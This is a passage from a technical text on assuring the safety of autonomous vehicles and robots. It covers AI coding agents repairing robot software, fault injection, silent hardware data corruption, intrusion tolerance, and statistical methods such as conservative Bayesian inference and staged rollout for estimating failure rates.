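To learn about a particular program, an assessor has to examine it, so people must be able to understand its code. At its 2026 meeting, IFIP WG 10.4 argued that understandability should become a research and engineering goal in its own right. Organisations increasingly deploy systems that no developer, operator or regulator fully understands. AI-written code makes this worse because it can result in a system that no human has reasoned about. The group is particularly concerned about reused code. It wants designers' intentions to be clear from the system, so that engineers can verify the system beforehand and investigate it after a failure.

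This is specialists' judgement, and they do not say how to measure understandability. One way would be to plant faults in a program and count how many an independent reviewer finds in a day. Understanding the code is not always enough either, since PX4's developers could easily read the two conversion lines. A computer-checked proof can show that code obeys a stated rule even if nobody has read the code, but someone still has to understand the rule and decide whether it is the right one.

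The best recent evidence on AI-written robot code comes from Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-SWE*. They took 236 real problems from 28 robotics projects and gave coding agents the original problem report and the unrepaired software. An agent succeeded if its repair passed the tests that the human developers had written for their own fix, without breaking any test that had worked before. These are average success rates over three runs:

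| Model | All problems | ROS 2 systems | Algorithm libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.5% | 48.5% | 69.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 54.1% | 50.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.4% | 46.3% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.8% | 39.8% | 49.0% |

Agents did worse on ROS 2, the current version of ROS, than on libraries of algorithms, which are more self-contained. The agents were also inconsistent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60.2% of the problems in at least one of three runs but only 51.7% in all three.

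A repair that passes the tests may still be wrong. Haratian and colleagues have not systematically audited the successful repairs, and the tests ran without a physical robot. Some correct repairs may have failed, because the tests for 26 problems used a name missing from the problem report. Computer load also affected the ROS 2 results. When the researchers graded 14 problems at once on a 12-core machine, the developers' own fixes failed on 15 ROS 2 problems, but 11 of those fixes passed when the machine was not busy.

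The problems come from general robot software, including navigation and control, so the success rates do not show whether an agent could write a guard to a safety-critical standard. A team that tries this should have someone other than the agent derive the tests from the requirements, because a model that misreads a requirement when writing the code may well misread it again when writing the test, and the faulty code will then pass.

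## Inject faults and attacks to test the protections

A car's backup computer can go through months of road tests without having to take over if nothing fails. To find out whether it would take over, engineers deliberately cause a failure, a technique called fault injection.

### Why coverage dominates

Coverage is the probability that a protection handles a fault correctly, given that the fault has occurred. Simple calculations about redundancy leave it out. Suppose that either of a car's two steering computers can steer alone, and that each fails independently on one trip in 10,000 (p = 10⁻⁴). If the car always copes with a single failure, it loses its steering only when both computers fail. If its coverage is c, the probability of losing the steering on a trip is about

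2p(1 − c) + p².

The first term is the probability that one computer fails and the car mishandles the failure, for example by following the faulty computer instead of the healthy one.

| Coverage | Probability of losing the steering on a trip |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10⁸ |
| 99.99% | 3 in 10⁸ |
| 99% | 2 in 10⁶ |
| 90% | 2 in 10⁵ |

With 99% coverage, the car is 200 times more likely to lose its steering than with perfect coverage. Raising coverage to 99.9% would help about as much as making both computers ten times more reliable. Adding a third computer with the same imperfect switching would raise the probability of losing steering to 3 in 10⁶, because the car could then mishandle the failure of any of three computers.

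Natural failures are too rare for a developer to measure coverage from them. One of the two computers fails about once in 5,000 trips, so seeing 300 failures would take about 1.5 million trips. Simulating 300 injected failures takes days. If the car handles all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 99%, as long as the injected faults are a fair sample of the real ones. Showing 99.99% coverage with the same confidence would take about 30,000 injections.

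### How an injection campaign works

1. Choose a fault model, meaning the kind of fault to imitate. It could be a flipped bit, a frozen camera image or a gripper that sticks shut. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) also distinguishes instant failures from gradual ones.
2. Choose a place, such as a processor register, a weight in a neural network or the command to the brakes.
3. Choose a moment and a duration.
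4. Run the vehicle in simulation without the fault, then repeat the run with it.
5. Confirm that the fault arrived as intended.
6. Compare the two runs and classify the outcome.

The fifth step is easy to skip. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, set out to delay a simulated robot arm's view of the scene by about 0.6, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only half a second of history by then, so all three settings produced the same half-second delay. Joy noticed and reported this; otherwise, the results would have seemed to show that the robot tolerated long delays as well as short ones.

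Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, provide a typical set of outcomes. They flipped random bits in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's driving software, once in each of 2,400 simulated motorway drives:

| Outcome | Share of injections |
|---|---|
| No effect on the car's commands | about 91% |
| The software crashed or hung | 7.35% |
| Wrong command to the steering, brakes or throttle, with no warning | 1.9% |
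| Safety hazard | None |

Most bit flips had no effect because the software recalculates everything many times a second, combines several sensors and smooths its commands. Finding no hazards in 2,400 runs shows only that fewer than about one flip in 800 is hazardous in these scenarios.

The crashes and hangs matter more for coverage. There were about 176 of them, and Jha and colleagues expected the car's backup systems to handle them but did not test this. The study therefore measured only how often the car would need those systems. If they handled 99% of the crashes and hangs, one or two would still leave the car without working driving software.

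### Selecting faults with a Bayesian network

Random injection wastes most of its runs on moments when no single fault could matter. Jha and colleagues therefore built DriveFI, a tool that predicts which faults will be dangerous before simulating them. It uses a safety margin, which is the distance the car can travel before hitting something minus the distance it needs to stop. It works as follows:

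1. Run each scenario without faults and record the software's variables in every scene (one camera frame).
2. Train a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities, to predict how a change in one variable will affect the others and the car's motion a moment later.
3. For every scene and each of 41 types of fault, put the wrong value into the network and calculate the new safety margin.
4. Keep the faults that turn a positive margin into a negative one, and simulate only those.

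In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle moves into its lane, which cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have had no effect.

The researchers applied DriveFI to three urban scenarios driven by Baidu's Apollo software. DriveFI selected 561 faults, of which 460 (82%) caused a hazard in simulation. All the hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In one scenario, the car was vulnerable when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake.

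Simulating all 98,400 possible faults in one scenario would have taken 615 days. DriveFI took less than four hours to select which faults to simulate. Jha and colleagues describe this as a 3,690-fold acceleration, but simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, which reduces the gain to about 250-fold.

The 82% measures how well DriveFI selects faults, not how often faults are dangerous. The 460 hazards it found amount to 0.16% of the about 295,000 possible faults across the three scenarios, and it may have missed others. Selected faults help engineers find weaknesses to repair. To estimate coverage, engineers need a sample of faults like the one in the LAAS experiments on a robot with two planning models, but with proportions closer to those of real faults.

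### Recent results from driving software and robots

In DriveFI's examples, the fault lasts for one frame, so its timing is critical. A flipped bit in a network's stored weights affects every frame until the software reloads the weights. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) studied such faults in the driver-assistance program OpenPilot. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues flipped two bits at a time, choosing either random bits or those that most distorted the planned path. They also compared flipping bits at random moments with flipping them at dangerous ones, such as when the car was close behind another vehicle.

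| Bits | Moment | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected | Dangerous | 24.5% | 61% |

In this experiment, the choice of bits mattered far more than when they were flipped. OpenPilot has over 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip, so an accidental double flip is very unlikely to hit one of the most harmful pairs. Standard error-correcting memory can also detect, but not repair, two flipped bits in the same word. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if the car has no such memory or keeps driving after the memory reports an error.

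In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used a more realistic set-up, hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the driving software runs on a small computer like one a vehicle might carry and a simulator provides the road. When the computer lost 10% of its camera frames, the car completed 94% of runs that involved following another vehicle but only 55% of those that involved overtaking one. Bit flips did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception. Similarly, the throttle command was the most common target among the faults DriveFI selected. A control error affects the car's motion immediately, whereas perception can correct itself in the next frame.

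Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write the fault tests. They estimate that this cuts preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to ten minutes. The runs themselves are no faster, so a campaign of 1,000 runs would still take 203 hours, down from 440. The generated tests gave much the same ranking of manoeuvres by vulnerability as hand-made ones, but the success rates differed (62% instead of 55% for overtaking with 10% of frames lost), so the generated tests are better for finding weak points than for estimating coverage.

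In robots, a silent failure can have worse physical consequences than an obvious one. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two learned models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. They either blacked out a camera, which makes the failure obvious, or froze its image, which still looks normal. When the wrist camera was faulty from the start, one of the models finished its task in 21% of simulated runs with a black image and in none with a frozen one. The physical consequences differed much more. The arm displaced other objects in 5% of runs with a black image and 43% with a frozen one, and it exerted sustained high force in none of the runs with a black image and 36% with a frozen one.

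Blacked-out images were not always safer than frozen ones. If the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, the arm dropped objects more often with a black image. Training a model on blacked-out images improved its success rate in some conditions but could also make it hit more things, which a developer who measured only completed tasks would miss.

A frozen image should be easy to detect, because noise makes successive images from a real camera differ slightly. A simple check for identical frames would turn this erratic failure into a silent one.

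### Processors that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without any sign of an error. Radiation can cause it, as can manufacturing defects that factory tests miss. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one chip in 1,000 in Google's data centres has such a defect. In tests, the median defective processor produced about one wrong output every 1,200 hours (820,000 per billion hours). The rate for machine-learning chips was similar.

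If the same figures applied to robotaxis with one main processor each, a fleet of 10,000 would contain about ten defective processors. A taxi with one of them, driven 5,000 hours a year, would produce about four wrong outputs a year, while most of the fleet would produce none. An average failure rate for the fleet would hide this difference. The figures come from data-centre chips, though, and car chips undergo different tests.

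Comparing two computers works well against such defects, because the second chip is unlikely to have the same one. Short self-tests when the car starts would work less well. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, found that the same instruction with the same inputs can give different results on a defective chip, depending on what the chip did just before. They tested over 3,000 suspect or known-defective servers and found errors on 100. Only one of those 100 servers produced errors in a test that repeated a single instruction.

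Checking for impossible values is not enough either. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in individual logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor. Only 1% of the corrupted values were infinities or "not a number", which software can easily recognise. About half were zeros, often because the defect had stopped a calculation from running. A zero can be a plausible value, and if it replaces the detector's confidence that a person is on the crossing, the person disappears from the object list.

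In 2026, IFIP WG 10.4 concluded that engineers can no longer assume hardware is a fully reliable foundation for software. Its reasons include the increasing complexity of processors and electrical interference between neighbouring circuits, which it regards as inherent in very small transistors. The group recommends treating a computer's hardware as a distributed system whose parts may fail separately. One promising approach is to build processors from chiplets, small units that engineers can isolate from one another. The group has not settled whether fault tolerance belongs in the whole computer, the chip, the chiplet or a smaller unit. Google's data support the group's conclusion, although they concern manufacturing defects more than the causes the group lists.

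### Attacks as faults with an intelligent cause

An attack is a fault whose location and timing the attacker can choose. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that 300 random bit flips did no harm to a robot-control model in simulation, while three selected flips reduced its success rate from 88% to zero. Surviving random faults is therefore very weak evidence that a system can survive attacks.

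Attacks also invalidate the calculation for the two steering computers. The figure of one in 10⁸ assumes that their failures are independent, but an attack that works on one computer will also work on an identical copy. The probability that both fail is then roughly the probability of a successful attack on one. Nobody can estimate that from past driving, because a fleet may go ten years without an intrusion before someone finds a flaw and uses it on every car at once.

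Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, engineers therefore identify what an attacker could affect, such as the brake commands, and rate the harm that would follow. They then rate how feasible each attack route is, for example by considering the time, expertise, equipment and access an attacker would need. These two ratings, rather than a failure rate, determine the risk and what to do about it. The standard also requires continued monitoring, because a feasibility rating can become out of date as soon as somebody publishes a tool that makes the attack easy.

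*The Second IFIP Workshop on Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security* (IFIP WG 10.4, 2022) was about a separate problem, surviving a successful intrusion, and one of its goals was to discuss quantitative measures of "cyber-survivability". Such a measure could resemble coverage, as the probability that the car stays safe once an attacker has taken over one component. Engineers can investigate that probability by giving testers control of the component, and they don't need to know how often attacks happen.

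Intrusion tolerance aims to keep a system working correctly while an attacker controls part of it. In *Why are we still far from safe and secure autonomous vehicles?* (2026), Esteves-Veríssimo proposes running each critical program on several different control computers, which act only on decisions they have agreed on. To tolerate f compromised computers, this usually takes N = 3f + 1 of them, for the following reason:

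- Compromised computers may never reply, so the others must be able to decide after N − f replies.
- The missing replies may come from slow but healthy computers, so up to f of the replies received may be false.
- The true replies must outnumber the false ones, so N − 2f > f, which means that N is at least 3f + 1.

Tolerating one intruder takes four computers. Three are enough if each has a small trusted component that prevents it from sending contradictory messages to the others. Esteves-Veríssimo also recommends rejuvenation, which means regularly restoring each computer to a clean state so that an attacker cannot take them over one by one.

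The scheme depends on the computers being different enough that one attack does not work on all of them. The Knight–Leveson experiment showed that different versions can share faults, and an attacker would look for those shared faults. Even four healthy computers will agree on the wrong answer if someone feeds a fake signal to a sensor they share, so Esteves-Veríssimo wants diverse sensors too.

### Do injected faults represent real ones?

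Measured coverage, the share of faults the car handles, depends on the mix of faults injected. Suppose 90% of real faults are silent and the car handles 99.9% of them, while the other 10% are erratic and it handles only 90% of those. Its true coverage is 98.9%. Injecting only silent faults would give a figure of 99.9% and underestimate the share of mishandled faults by a factor of about 11.

There is good evidence that common fault models misrepresent the mix of errors that faults cause. Many software tools flip one bit at a time, but Tung and colleagues found that single flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors in their simulated processor. They also found that defects rarely altered a number's exponent, which determines its size. Zhao and colleagues searched mainly exponent and sign bits because flipping those did the most damage. The two studies are not directly comparable, since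 Tung and colleagues studied permanent defects in logic and Zhao and colleagues studied flips in memory, but Zhao and colleagues' collision rates are still best read as a worst case.

Even the detailed simulation by Tung and colleagues assumes that a defect holds one signal permanently at 0 or 1, and Vavelidou and colleagues consider current models of defects inaccurate. Software tools that flip bits in a network's numbers cannot reproduce a fault that makes the chip execute the wrong instruction, according to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026). Exposing a chip to a particle beam is more realistic, but *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that it reveals little about how faults spread inside the chip. Tung and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which software tools inject errors in the proportions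 that detailed hardware simulations produce.

There are no comparable data on how often a learned detector makes each kind of mistake. Testers can delete a pedestrian from the object list thousands of times and confirm that a lidar guard stops the car each time. But if every run has clear weather, the result does not apply to fog. Deleting pedestrians also does not reproduce the case of the wheelchair user, who is on the list under the wrong label.

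## Estimate the failure rate from tests and road experience

Fault injection shows how a car handles faults that engineers have chosen, but not how often the car will hurt someone. To estimate how often, assessors need to observe the car driving in conditions like those it will face in service. The simplest evidence is a long period of driving without failures.

### The failure-free rule

Suppose a car has probability p of failing in each mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). When n is 3/p, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. A car that drives 3/p miles without failing has therefore passed a test that a car with a failure rate of p or more would fail at least 95% of the time. In classical statistics, this gives 95% confidence that the rate is below p. The same calculation works for hours if p is the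 probability of failure per hour.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the rule to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse takes

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. The table applies the rule to hourly targets, for cars that each drive 5,000 hours a year. The first target is roughly the accident rate of an average German driver, according to Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*.

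| Target, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | 100 test cars | 10,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (any accident) | 300,000 | 7 months | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (the EU's figure for deaths) | 30 million | 60 years | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁹ (aviation, one failure condition) | 3 billion | 6,000 years | 60 years |

These are minimum figures, because even a good car may fail the test. A car twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p miles without a failure, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p to 4.7/p, or 435 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example. Small improvements are even harder to show. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer at all, and that about 43 people would die over that distance.

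The rule also assumes that the car, the roads and the people on them stay the same. A clean record on motorways is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate on city streets.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

Two articles from 1993 argue that no realistic amount of testing can support a claim like the one in the last row. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini imagined an assessor who starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally likely. If the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another s hours is

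t / (t + s).

When a system has run for some time without failure, an assessor can give it even odds of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of surviving a billion more is one in a million. An assessor who wants to claim much higher reliability must have believed most of that claim before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered what could support such a belief, including a good development process, experience with earlier products, diverse versions and mathematical proof. They concluded that none of these could make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude.

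Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, reached the same conclusion about testing and showed that combining separately tested versions of a program does not avoid the problem. Testing two versions to a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ each is feasible, but multiplying the rates to get 10⁻¹⁰ is valid only if the versions fail independently. Checking independence at such low rates requires testing for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the complete system.

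Neither argument shows that such systems are unsafe. Some airliners have since flown enough to show that they were very safe, but nobody could have known this from the tests done before they entered service.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The classical rule leaves out everything an assessor knows before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one. If they choose a convenient curve instead, its shape may determine the answer, because a test with no failures contains little information to correct it.

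Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for much less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with that statement, and CBI finds the one that gives the least support to the claim. For a claim that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε, the lowest confidence after n failure-free miles is

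C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the worst case, a car that meets its goal has a failure rate of exactly ε, the highest the goal allows, and a car that misses its goal has a failure rate just above p. The second rate violates the claim by the smallest possible margin, so it takes more failure-free miles to cast doubt on it than on any higher rate.

For a claim of at most 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, a goal of 10⁻⁹ and 100 million failure-free miles, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.905 and (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.368. With a prior confidence of 90%,

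C = 0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 96%.

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Confidence in the claim after 100 million failure-free miles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 96% |

The classical rule gives 63% for the same miles, whatever the assessor believed.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the RAND calculation with a safety goal a hundred times better than human driving. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. At a prior confidence of about 50%, the assessor needs about as many miles as in the RAND calculation. At 95%, the prior alone is enough, and the assessor needs no road testing.

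Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) cannot justify claiming a failure rate lower than the goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is any lower.

### What can justify the prior

According to Zhao and colleagues, the best basis for a prior is a safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as a simple guard that stops the car. As with a channel that may be perfect, the assessor can base initial confidence in the subsystem on the record of similar subsystems, then lower it to allow for poor data. Simulation without failures can raise it a little.

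Engineers can also estimate the failure rate from a model of how accidents happen. Popov and colleagues divide driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at a junction or between junctions, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. The model calculates how often a hazard will coincide with a perception or planning failure and end in an accident. This needs far less driving than counting accidents would, because hazards and missed detections are common enough to measure. The model's accuracy depends on the miss rates that engineers put into it.

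A strong prior is easier to defend for a drone with a simple guard than for a city robotaxi. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to support priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars. Well-supported arguments can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the examples of the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, which had both been through costly safety assessments.

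After a fatal accident, CBI adds at least as many miles to the classical requirement as it saves before one. Suppose the car with the 69 million clean miles then kills somebody. Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, restoring 95% confidence takes about 1.56 billion miles in total, compared with 435 million under the classical rule. This is because they assume that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre may always burst. The assumption hardly matters before an accident. But in the worst case, a car that meets its goal has exactly this rate, so a death is overwhelming evidence that the car does not meet it. Setting the limit at 10⁻¹¹ instead reduces the total to about 710 million miles. Assessors should therefore agree on the limit before the first accident, when nobody knows who will benefit from it.

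### Confidence bootstrapping

A developer needs many cars on the road to collect hundreds of millions of miles, but should not deploy that many without confidence in their safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a cyclic dependency. Bootstrapping is meant to break the cycle. The developer starts with a small fleet and uses each safe period to justify a somewhat larger one.

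An example that Strigini (2025) gave in a talk on airliners shows why this can work. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a 10⁻² chance. A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of about 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is one of the bad 10%. After 1,000 safe flights, a model that bad is no longer plausible, because it would have had only about four chances in 100,000 of surviving so long. The most worrying possibility is now a model that crashes about once in 1,000 flights, which is often enough to matter but rare enough that it could have had no accidents so far. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proves a theorem for this worst case. Under it, the risk on the next flight is at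 most about 4 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 safe flights, and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ after a million.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this into a way of managing a rollout. Instead of claiming a failure rate for the car's whole life, the developer claims that the fleet will probably have no accident in its next, limited stage. To illustrate, take an assessor who is 90% sure that a car is good enough to have practically no serious accidents in service, and who assumes the worst about the remaining 10%:

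| Length of the next stage | Lowest probability of completing it without a serious accident |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the distance driven so far | 99.6% |
| The same distance again | 97.4% |
| Ten times the distance driven so far | 92.7% |

Only the ratio matters, so a developer who wants to keep the risk of each stage below 1% has to expand gradually, however many miles the fleet has already driven.

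Aviation already works roughly like this. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while tests before certification might include only 1,000 flights. Those tests cannot justify confidence in tens of millions of flights, but they can help to justify operating a small fleet for its first six months.

Bootstrapping is weakest at the first stage. Before the car has driven any miles, the assessor above can promise only a 90% chance of avoiding a serious accident, and the people exposed to the other 10% include pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Bootstrapping limits how many people face that risk, but the decision to start has to be justified by the design, the guards and the tests. A safety driver protects the public during this stage, but the safe miles are then evidence about the car and driver together.

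### New software and new cities

The calculations so far assume that the car doesn't change, but robotaxi companies keep updating their software. They could never support a strong claim about the failure rate if they discarded all earlier evidence after every update, but keeping all of it would mean assuming that no update makes the car more likely to fail.

Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to this problem by adding a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million miles that it needed. The new version then needs the following to support the same claim:

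| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt therefore adds 19 million miles to the driving required. The old version's record cannot remove this doubt, because in the worst case the old version was nearly perfect and the update broke it. A longer record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one, since it makes this worst case more believable.

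A completely new car would need only 69 million miles, fewer than the last figure, because its calculation assumes 90% confidence that it meets its engineering goal. In the update calculation, the assessor's only direct claim about the new version is that it is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor who has good independent reasons to trust the new version should state them. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives further results for cases where there is evidence of improvement.

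Failure-free driving in one season can increase confidence in a car's safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in winter and now faces summer in the same city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. The car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises confidence in its summer safety from 84.4% to about 89.9%, as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little. The numbers are illustrative, and the method doesn't yet cover changes to the software.

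Disengagements are common enough to count, so some analysts have tried to use their trend as a short cut to estimating reliability. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the forecasts useful for planning tests. These models extrapolate the improvement that comes from fixing bugs. But the trend has two serious flaws as evidence of safety. First, human drivers intervene needlessly when they distrust the car and fail to intervene when they trust it too much, so the count depends partly on their trust. Second, steady improvement over fifty updates does not show that the fifty-first is harmless, and a model that extrapolates the trend will keep predicting improvement until the next failure occurs.

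### When a cautious analysis is too optimistic

Assessors often have to use logs designed for another purpose. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens if a log records that a component failed but not how it failed.

The example is a safety monitor that either allows the driving software's plan or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous plan. A detailed log counts the two kinds of failure separately, while a coarse log records only their total. The assessor is 90% sure that the monitor meets a goal of about one failure in nine billion decisions. The assessor applies CBI to whichever log is available.

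As long as the monitor never fails, both logs justify the same confidence. After one failure, the results differ enormously:

| What the assessor has | Further correct decisions needed to restore 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Coarse log | About 10¹⁰ |
| Detailed log, with evidence that no monitor can be entirely free of either kind of failure | About 10¹³ |
| Detailed log, without that evidence | No number is enough |

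The first two figures apply after roughly 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. At ten decisions a second, they correspond to about 30 years and 30,000 years of driving, spread over the fleet.

The last row shows the reason most clearly. A sceptic can argue that a good monitor of this design would never, for example, intervene needlessly. If it does so even once, the sceptic concludes that it is not a good monitor, and no later performance can disprove that. The sceptic cannot make this argument from the coarse log, because it does not record which kind of failure happened. CBI guarantees the most cautious conclusion only for the data and statistical model the assessor supplies. If details are missing, its conclusion may be more optimistic than the full record would justify.

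As a remedy, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor repeat the calculation for every possible split of the failures between the two kinds and use the lowest result. A log that records the kind of each failure is better, but it takes work. If the car brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to decide whether the monitor was right.

They found a similar problem with the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about it, worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long failure-free run may only mean that the car has been on an easy stretch of road. The paper deals with a single component and illustrative targets, so its figures do not translate into crash rates, but the warning applies to any fleet whose records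 contain little more than the word "disengagement".

### Scenario-based testing and importance sampling

Most miles a car drives are uneventful, so scenario-based testing sets up difficult situations on purpose, usually in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that the industry has adopted this method without a sound way to decide when to stop testing or to estimate how much risk remains.

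A count of passed scenarios does not answer either question. Testers may cover every combination of weather, speed and road type on their list, but coverage of a list does not translate into a probability of crashing. To get one, they need to know how often each type of scenario occurs in service. The overall probability of failure per scenario is then

θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ,

where θᵢ is now the car's failure probability in scenarios of type i, and wᵢ is the share of driving that they make up.

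Importance sampling uses such shares to estimate rare failures efficiently. Suppose that one turn in 10,000 involves a pedestrian hidden by low sun, and that the car fails in 1% of those turns and in no others. Its true failure rate is one in a million. Simulating ordinary traffic would take 100 million turns to produce about 100 failures. The testers instead proceed as follows:

1. They make half of the simulated turns low-sun turns, which is 5,000 times their natural share.
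2. They run 20,000 turns, of which 10,000 have low sun, and observe about 100 failures.
3. They divide each failure by 5,000 to correct for the exaggeration.
4. The estimate is 100 / 5,000 / 20,000, or one in a million.

The testers needed only 20,000 runs instead of 100 million. However, if low-sun turns are ten times as common as the testers believe, the estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also omits any type of scenario that the simulator never generates.

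Scenario-based testing is not always the best way to find faults either. Zhao and colleagues prove that the answer depends on where the fault is. Imagine 10,000 tests, 100 types of scenario, and a fault that affects 1% of the scenarios of one type:

| Share of driving that the affected type makes up | Chance of finding the fault by random driving | Chance with 100 tests of each type |
|---|---|---|
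| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Random driving is better at finding common faults, which do more harm, while testing every type equally is better at finding rare ones. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the bugs were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such bugs hardly reduces the risk, so they propose testing until the estimated remaining risk is acceptable, rather than until the list is complete.

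The estimate also has to allow for differences between the simulator and the road. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these samples give only 83%. Running 4,000 simulations raises it to 91%. The simulator meets the 95% target only after the testers improve it, and it then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%).

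This check works for near misses because they are frequent. A crash that happens once in a million scenarios will almost certainly not occur in the 500 road scenarios, so almost any simulator that produces few crashes will seem to match the road data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and want to combine the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physics and development.

### What the robotaxi record shows

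Robotaxis have now driven far enough for direct comparisons with people. In September 2026 Waymo published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Compared with human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
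| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |

The baseline on Waymo's data hub is the human crash rate on surface streets, which excludes motorways.

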